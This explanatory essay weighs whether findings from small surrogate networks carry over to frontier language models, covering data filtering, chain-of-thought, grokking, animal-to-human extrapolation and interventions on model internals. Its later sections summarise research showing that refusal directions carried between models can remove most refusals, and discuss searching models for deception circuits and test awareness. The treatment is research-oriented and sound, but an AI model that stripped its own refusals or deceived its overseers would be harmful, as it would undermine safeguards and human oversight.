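A second source of error would remain even with perfect tuning. Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of excellent text and a trillion of ordinary text. A 10-billion-token run can use only the excellent text and see each passage once, but a trillion-token run on the same text would have to repeat it 100 times. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that for models trained on captioned images, good data loses value as it is repeated, so how strictly to filter depends on the length of the training run. König and colleagues mention several studies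 in which scaling laws held only while the make-up of the training data stayed the same.

Small runs can still help developers choose data despite both problems. The second problem is predictable, because a developer knows in advance how often the large run will repeat its text and can repeat a smaller sample equally often in the small run.

### Is chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is real reasoning or an imitation of worked solutions in the training data. They trained very small transformers from scratch on artificial puzzles, such as replacing every letter in a sequence with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, or shifting all the letters by some number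 of positions within the sequence. The training data included the intermediate steps.

The networks did well on puzzles like those in their training data but badly on new combinations of operations, new lengths and new formats. Some wrote plausible steps followed by a wrong answer. A little extra training on the new puzzles restored their performance. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had learned more patterns rather than a general skill, and concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning in language models breaks down outside the training distribution.

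The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected in an essay that year that the puzzles don't require the kind of reasoning in dispute. Each has one fixed procedure, so solving it doesn't involve weighing alternatives, noticing mistakes or changing approach. Goedecke also argued that these abilities may require a much larger model that can reason in language.

This objection to the conclusion about large models is sound, though it doesn't undermine the experiment itself. The small networks differed from a frontier model in size, in the breadth of their data and in having had no reinforcement learning on hard problems, and any of these differences might affect whether general reasoning develops. The paper also concludes that large models lack an ability, and findings from simplified networks are weakest as evidence for that kind of claim. A network that has seen only a few letter puzzles has had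 little opportunity to learn anything more general.

The experiment does refute the idea that training on written-out steps is enough by itself to produce general reasoning. It also gives a reason to test large models on problems unlike their training data. Such problems are hard to find when the data include much of the internet. Small networks are useful mainly because researchers know exactly which problems are new to them. An experiment that widened the training data step by step, and recorded when the failures began to shrink, would be more informative about large models than the original.

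### Outliers and grokking

Some phenomena are hard to study in small networks because they seem to occur only in large ones. In *LLM.int8()*, for example, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to save memory by rounding the numbers in language models to 8 bits. Standard rounding worked on small models but failed at about 6.7 billion parameters. At that size, a few channels in the residual stream had activations up to 20 times larger than the rest, in every layer. Rounding coarse enough to cover these outliers erased the differences between the ordinary values.

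The threshold of 6.7 billion parameters, above which models had tolerated 8-bit rounding poorly, resulted from one way of training large models, although it had looked like a plain effect of size. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters that tolerated 8-bit rounding well. They traced the difficulty largely to training choices, including weight decay and the number format used in training.

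Grokking is the reverse case, easy to produce in small networks and hard to find in large ones. A network groks when it memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then improves sharply. The modular-addition networks are the standard example. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for general addition formed gradually during the delay, and that the sharp improvement came once the circuit was complete and the network had discarded what it had memorised.

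Jeffares and van der Schaar report that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have failed so far. The effect weakens as the dataset grows. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data, such as images, by making the starting weights far larger than usual. A plausible reason for the failures is that grokking requires a network that can memorise its whole training set and keep training on it, whereas developers show a large language model most of its text only once or a few times.

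Barez and colleagues also conclude that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to large-scale pretraining. For example, the number of steps between memorising and generalising in a modular-addition network is not a reliable predictor of when a frontier model will acquire a skill. The vaguer lesson that internal structures form before the abilities that depend on them has carried over better. Researchers have seen this in other language models too, for instance when attention patterns that follow grammar appeared before scores on a grammar test improved.

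### Five causes of failure

These cases involve five different causes, some of which are easier than others to detect with small networks alone.

| Cause | Example | Can small experiments reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| An uncontrolled training setting | Lottery tickets, choice of data | Yes, by varying the setting |
| An artefact of the analysis method | Simplified bracket networks | Yes, by testing on unfamiliar inputs |
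| A mechanism built in by design | In-context gradient descent | Often, by training on ordinary text |
| Different training data | Letter puzzles, grokking | Partly, by using more varied data |
| Regime change | An ability that no small model has | Only if the change occurs at an affordable size |

Several cases have more than one cause. The regression networks had unusual training data and a task that called for one particular mechanism. Repeated text can be attributed to the data or to the length of training. The classification is still useful because each cause calls for a different experiment.

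When a finding fails to transfer, researchers tend to suspect first that larger models work in a fundamentally different way, and they have often been wrong. Gale and colleagues blamed size and complexity for the missing lottery tickets, but results differed between networks of nearly equal size, and changing the learning rate was enough to recover the tickets. Activation outliers seemed to appear at a particular number of parameters, but that pattern did not hold when other researchers trained larger models differently. If a finding holds only at small scale, the cause may be a setting that developers happen to change as they scale up, rather than size itself.

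An apparent regime change can also result from how researchers score a model. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten digits are right, and the model's errors on the digits are independent. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 95%, its score rises from 11% to 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although accuracy on each digit improved only modestly. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported cases, but not all. Sharp changes also appear in measures that give partial credit and in models' internal representations.

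Real regime changes are therefore probably rarer than failed transfers, but they are the hardest to guard against. The other four causes can often be detected in experiments on small networks. For example, if a ranking of datasets flips between two learning rates, the developer can tell without training a large model that at least one of the two results will not carry over. But even when every small experiment agrees, a regime change may still alter the result at a size that none of them reached.

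## How can a claim carried over from a surrogate be tested on the target?

Even if every experiment on small networks finds the same mechanism, a frontier model may lack it, so researchers eventually have to examine the frontier model itself. But if they can find out how that model works, it is unclear why they needed a surrogate. Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1990s about a similar problem, which arises when scientists test chemicals on animals to learn how those chemicals affect people.

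### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose a chemical causes cancer in rats through a series of reactions. Rats are a good guide to humans only if the same reactions happen in people. But anyone who knew this would already know that the chemical causes cancer in people, and would not need the rats. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, credits this objection to Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, and to Daniel Steel, who called it the extrapolator's circle in a 2008 book.

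Surrogate networks raise the same circularity problem. We would seem to need to know how a frontier model adds before we could know that a toy network is a good guide to how it adds.

Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, objects to assuming that findings carry over unless someone knows a reason why they wouldn't. The objection is that this rewards ignorance, because the less researchers know about two systems, the fewer differences they can name. By this rule, the case for extrapolating to a frontier model would be strongest if its developer published nothing about it.

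### Comparing only some of the stages

Steel proposes comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the animal, stage by stage, and then compare the animal with humans only at the stages where important differences are likely. If any important earlier difference would also show up at a later stage, they can check only the later stage, which Steel calls a bottleneck.

His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage was similar in all of them. In the second stage, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Rats were therefore the better guide to its effect on humans,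 and researchers could establish this without tracing the whole process in humans or deliberately exposing anyone to the poison.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that this does not escape the circle, because the comparisons required studies of humans or human samples, which they think made the rats redundant. This seems too strong, since human samples can show how people process aflatoxin without showing that it gives them cancer, and the rat experiments help fill that gap. Data about the target make a surrogate redundant only if they could answer the question on their own.

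Their objection about bottlenecks is more serious, because researchers can miss a route that bypasses the stage they check. Doctors once expected certain drugs to prevent deaths after heart attacks by reducing extra heartbeats. In a trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those taking either of two such drugs died of cardiac arrest or an irregular heartbeat, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo. The drugs had also set off a harmful mechanism that nobody suspected.

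Khosrowi adds that the method worked for aflatoxin partly because people had already been exposed to it. Policymakers often want to predict the effect of something new, such as giving out free bed nets to prevent malaria. Some communities have used the nets for fishing, and until people in a new community have nets, there are no data on whether they hang them up. Even so, Guala's *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2010) calls Steel's account the best available, but suggests that some extrapolation may not need it.

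### Why the circle is less of a problem for networks

A frontier model's developer can run experiments on it directly, which nobody can do with a black hole, so Khosrowi's problem mainly affects claims about models that nobody has trained yet.

The transformer architecture creates some bottlenecks. Only attention moves information between positions, so a transformer that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark must have carried information about the opening mark through attention heads. But a large model has many heads in many layers, so the information may take several routes. A researcher who checks only the route found in a surrogate could miss the others.

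A surrogate can also help researchers decide where to look, even if it isn't good evidence about the target. If a mechanism depends on two heads working together in a model with 10,000 heads, there are about 50 million pairs to test. If a surrogate narrows the candidates to 20 heads, there are 190. Once researchers have found the pair and confirmed what it does in the target, their conclusion no longer depends on the surrogate, though the surrogate may have made the search feasible.

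### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

#### The same behaviour

Matching outputs are weak evidence for a shared mechanism, just as correct sums were weak evidence for any one method of addition. Sharkey and colleagues give further examples from image recognition, where networks may identify an elephant more by the texture of its hide than by its shape, or a fish by the fingers of the person holding it. Such a network could match a person's accuracy on ordinary photographs while recognising the animals differently.

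#### Matching representations

A stronger test checks whether the target represents the same quantities as the surrogate. A match rules out mechanisms that don't represent those quantities, but the target may represent a quantity without using it. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study which found that information shared by several language models had little causal influence on their predictions.

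Two models' representations can also be similar overall but differ greatly in other ways. Armstrong and colleagues compared models halfway through their layers and found an average similarity of 0.84 on a common measure with a maximum of 1. When they mismatched the prompts as a control, the average was 0.01. Yet a linear map that predicted one model's activations from another's on one subject usually did worse on other subjects than guessing the average activation.

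#### A surprising prediction

A surrogate may imply something about the target's outputs that nobody would otherwise expect. For example, a sparse model's method of counting brackets predicted mistakes in dense models. With the invented numbers from that example, finding these mistakes raised the chance that the models share a method only from 50% to 66%, because dense models might well have made them even with a different method. If such models would have made them only 5% of the time, the chance would have risen to 95%.

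*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a prediction about a single mistake. Gemma-3-27B usually said that a computer function returned whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min", and an automated investigator suspected that these names caused the error. If so, renaming the inputs should prevent the error, whereas an error caused by a general weakness at arithmetic would probably remain. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 in 30 responses to 1 in 30. This is good evidence that the names caused the mistake, but it does not identify the circuit responsible.

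#### An intervention at the predicted place

The strongest test is to change the part of the target identified using the surrogate and check for the predicted effect. Researchers should also make changes of the same size elsewhere, because a large enough disturbance can change almost any behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a direction linked to misalignment, carried from one model to another, changed the second model's behaviour about as much as random directions did.

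This order is approximate. A precise and unusual prediction about outputs can be better evidence than an intervention that merely makes the model worse at a task.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is a patching experiment, like the one with the capitals of France and Italy, in which a proposed explanation predicts the exact answer after the swap. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it adds the first two and stores their sum in a particular place before adding the third. To test this:

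1. Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3, which gives 6.
2. Run it on 5 + 9 + 4, which gives 18, and record the activity at that place.
3. Run 1 + 2 + 3 again, but insert the recorded activity.

If the place holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network now has 14 from the second problem and 3 from the first, so it should answer 17. Other explanations predict different answers:

| What the place holds | Answer after the swap |
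|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |
| Only the first number | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 14 + 3 = 17 |
| The final answer | 18 |

Researchers repeat this with many pairs of problems and count how often the network gives the predicted answer. A simple description is a causal abstraction of the network if every quantity in it has a place in the network and swaps there always have the predicted effect. Such a description leaves out most of what the neurons do but is correct about how the quantities affect one another.

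The swap in the example does not rule out the possibility that the place holds the first two numbers separately, because the answer would then also be 17. To test this, the researchers would have to look for a smaller part of the activity that holds only the first number. If swapping that part changes the answer to 10, the network has not yet combined the numbers at that place.

A surrogate can supply the predictions for this kind of test. Researchers make the same swap in the surrogate and the target, at places they think correspond, and compare the answers. The two networks should agree even where the surrogate makes mistakes. This is a much stricter test than comparing their answers to ordinary problems.

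The test works only if researchers keep the translation between the surrogate and the target simple. A complicated enough translation could do the computation itself, and the networks would seem to match even if the target worked differently. Researchers should also choose which places in the networks to compare using one set of inputs and test them on another, since a search through thousands of places will find some that match by chance.

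Even a well-supported explanation may need revision. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers explained small networks that had learned a family of mathematical operations. A second team thought the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third team then found both explanations incomplete and proposed a broader one that covered both.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

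Besides the refusal direction, Armstrong and colleagues carried two others between their 110 pairs of models. The pairs came from 11 chat models, each serving as both source and target. The researchers defined the three directions as follows:

- **Refusal:** the average activations on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it should make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model comply with harmful ones.
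- **Correctness:** activations on correct answers minus activations on incorrect ones. The researchers used it to choose answers in two multiple-choice tests, ARC and TruthfulQA.
- **Sentiment:** activations on positive reviews minus activations on negative ones, used to classify new reviews.

In one study, researchers used a linear map that predicts the target model's activations from the source model's. They applied the map to each of the source's directions and compared the carried direction with the target's own. For example, if the target's own direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 80% and the carried direction raised them from 0% to 60%, the carried direction recovered 75% of the effect.

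| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal recovered | ARC gain recovered | TruthfulQA gain recovered | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same questions, plus prompts of the relevant kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The targets' own sentiment directions averaged 89.5% accuracy. The negative figure means answers chosen with the carried direction were less accurate than the target's normal answers. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect.

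The difference in size between the models hardly mattered. When the map included relevant prompts, a refusal direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters recovered 101% of the effect in one with 70 billion, and a direction from the larger model recovered 96% in the smaller one.

#### When it fails

The choice of prompts mattered much more, because a linear map can't capture a difference that is absent from its data. Maths problems are all harmless, so a map fitted only to them can't capture what sets harmful requests apart. The correctness direction depends on how a model represents a question followed by an answer, but the 600 ARC questions among the ordinary questions were given without answers.

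Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score, *c*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the map's data vary strongly along the direction. They prove that, if the two models' activations are linearly related on the relevant prompts, the angle *θ* between the carried direction, averaged over noise, and the target's own direction satisfies

sin *θ* ≤ *κ* × √(1 − *c*²).

Here *κ* is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. The ordinary questions gave a coverage of 0.88 for refusal, so the angle could be as large as 28° even if *κ* is 1. Adding relevant prompts raised coverage to 0.995 and lowered this limit to about 6°. In the experiments, refusal directions recovered 99% of the effect on average when coverage was at least 0.95, and 4% when it was below 0.8.

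For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough, but an unlucky choice of prompts could recover as little as 44%. The direction worked at a layer halfway through most models, but in Qwen2.5-72B even the model's own direction had no effect until three quarters of the way through.

#### What it shows about a shared mechanism

The refusal results are causal, so they show that the target's later layers respond to the carried direction, but not how the target computes that direction from the words of a request. Two models could recognise harmful requests in different ways and still represent the result in corresponding directions. Armstrong and colleagues did not test circuits, and they used the correctness and sentiment directions only to read information from the models, so those results do not establish that the models use that information.

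The 102% figure is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. A map fitted to harmful and harmless requests can predict how the target represents each kind. The carried direction will then be close to the difference between the target's own activations on the two kinds, which is how the researchers define its refusal direction. This requires the source to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but not to refuse the harmful ones. Mistral-7B, one of the sources, refused only 9% of harmful requests. The 54% recovered with ordinary questions is better evidence that the models already corresponded, because the researchers did not add harmful requests when fitting that map.

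The extrapolator's circle also applies here. The 32 prompts used to carry the refusal direction over were also enough to find it directly in the target, with 97% recovery compared with 103% for the carried direction, so the source model saved no work. For ARC, the carried direction did far better than anything the researchers could build from the target's activations without knowing the right answers. But those answers are the same for every model, so anyone who still has the labelled questions can run them through the target. Doing this with 200 questions recovered 109%.

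### Replacement models and missing circuits

The proxy fidelity problem that Barez and colleagues describe is a reason to run such tests even when researchers have fitted a replacement model to its target. The replacement may contain circuits that the target lacks, and it may also be missing some of the target's own circuits.

Suppose that all the formal letters in the data used to fit a replacement model are long, and all the informal ones are short. The target might respond to formality and the replacement to length, yet both would give the same output for every letter. A researcher would find a circuit for length in the replacement and wrongly attribute it to the target. Interchange interventions could reveal the error, because swapping only the information about length between letters would change the replacement's output but not the target's.

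Concluding that the target lacks a circuit because the replacement does is even riskier. Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who find no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation. Suppose the model had a 10% chance of containing such a circuit before the search, and the search detects an existing circuit 30% of the time and never gives a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers the chance only to 7.2%. With a 95% detection rate, it would fall to 0.6%.

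Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they examined, for instance by reporting that they found no deception circuit among the parts with the largest estimated effects. Readers also need to know how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Researchers can measure this by planting quirks in a model and searching for them, but success on planted quirks may not carry over to behaviours that models develop by themselves.

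Karvonen and colleagues tested this with three kinds of tool that had helped find planted behaviours, including sparse autoencoders. They collected oddities in models' responses, mostly to prompts from real conversations. An AI agent then had to predict whether a given change to the prompt would make the odd behaviour more or less common. None of the tools made its predictions better than they were when it only read the conversation. One tool, which described the model's activations in ordinary language, explicitly stated the relevant cause only 0.6% of the time. The agent could read activations but not change them, so the result does not count against interventions. Most of the behaviours were also quite unlike deception. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a tool that finds planted deception 95% of the time would find natural deception equally often.

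### Which tests can outsiders run?

Outsiders can usually run only two of the four tests on a frontier model whose developer keeps the weights private.

| Test | Access needed | Can outsiders run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Outputs | Yes |
| Matching representations | Activations | No |
| Surprising prediction about outputs | Outputs | Yes |
| Intervention at the predicted place | Ability to change activations or weights | No |

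The best option for outsiders is therefore to use a surrogate to predict an unusual mistake, publish the prediction, and then test the frontier model for it. They could also ask the developer to run an intervention, but they would have to trust the developer's report. Outsiders can run all four tests on open models, though they would still have to argue that the results apply to a closed one.

Carrying a direction over also requires access to the target's activations. Developers have a reason to restrict that access, because Armstrong and colleagues found that carried directions could remove most of the refusals that a model's own direction controls.

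### Is it worth studying small models?

A developer's own researchers can run all of these tests on a frontier model, so they may not need to spend years on small models. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommended a "pragmatic" approach that starts from a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a safety goal. Researchers first try simple methods such as prompting, steering and probes (small classifiers that read information from activations), and develop something more complicated only if these fail. The team still values curiosity-driven research, but recommends setting a time limit and checking the findings on a proxy task.

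In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported this with Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that probes are boring but work, and that safety will require a range of methods.

Gao takes the opposing side in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* and hopes to learn from small models how to build tools for larger ones. One reader replied to Google DeepMind's post that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for instance, could hardly have foreseen how their theories would change the world. This is a fair objection to funding only research with a clear use. But many projects with no clear use lead nowhere, so the argument gives no particular reason to study small transformers rather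 than something else.

A year later, Barez and colleagues warned that waiting for complete understanding could delay useful systems, and that overinvesting in interpretability could take resources from other safety work. They note that fitting one advanced kind of replacement model to a 9-billion-parameter network can take thousands of GPU hours. But they also expect researchers will need to study models' internals in the near term to diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. They recommend spreading investment across several approaches.

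The evidence so far favours the pragmatic side when researchers already know what they are looking for. They could find the refusal direction directly in the target, and could probably have found the direction for quotation marks the same way. The bracket-counting mistake is the best example on the ambitious side, but it is only one example and involved small dense models.

Pragmatic researchers also have to extrapolate. A proxy task is useful only if success on it carries over to the safety problem it stands in for. The tools in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment had worked on planted behaviours before they failed on natural ones. Today's frontier model is also a surrogate for the next one, which nobody can test until a developer has trained it.
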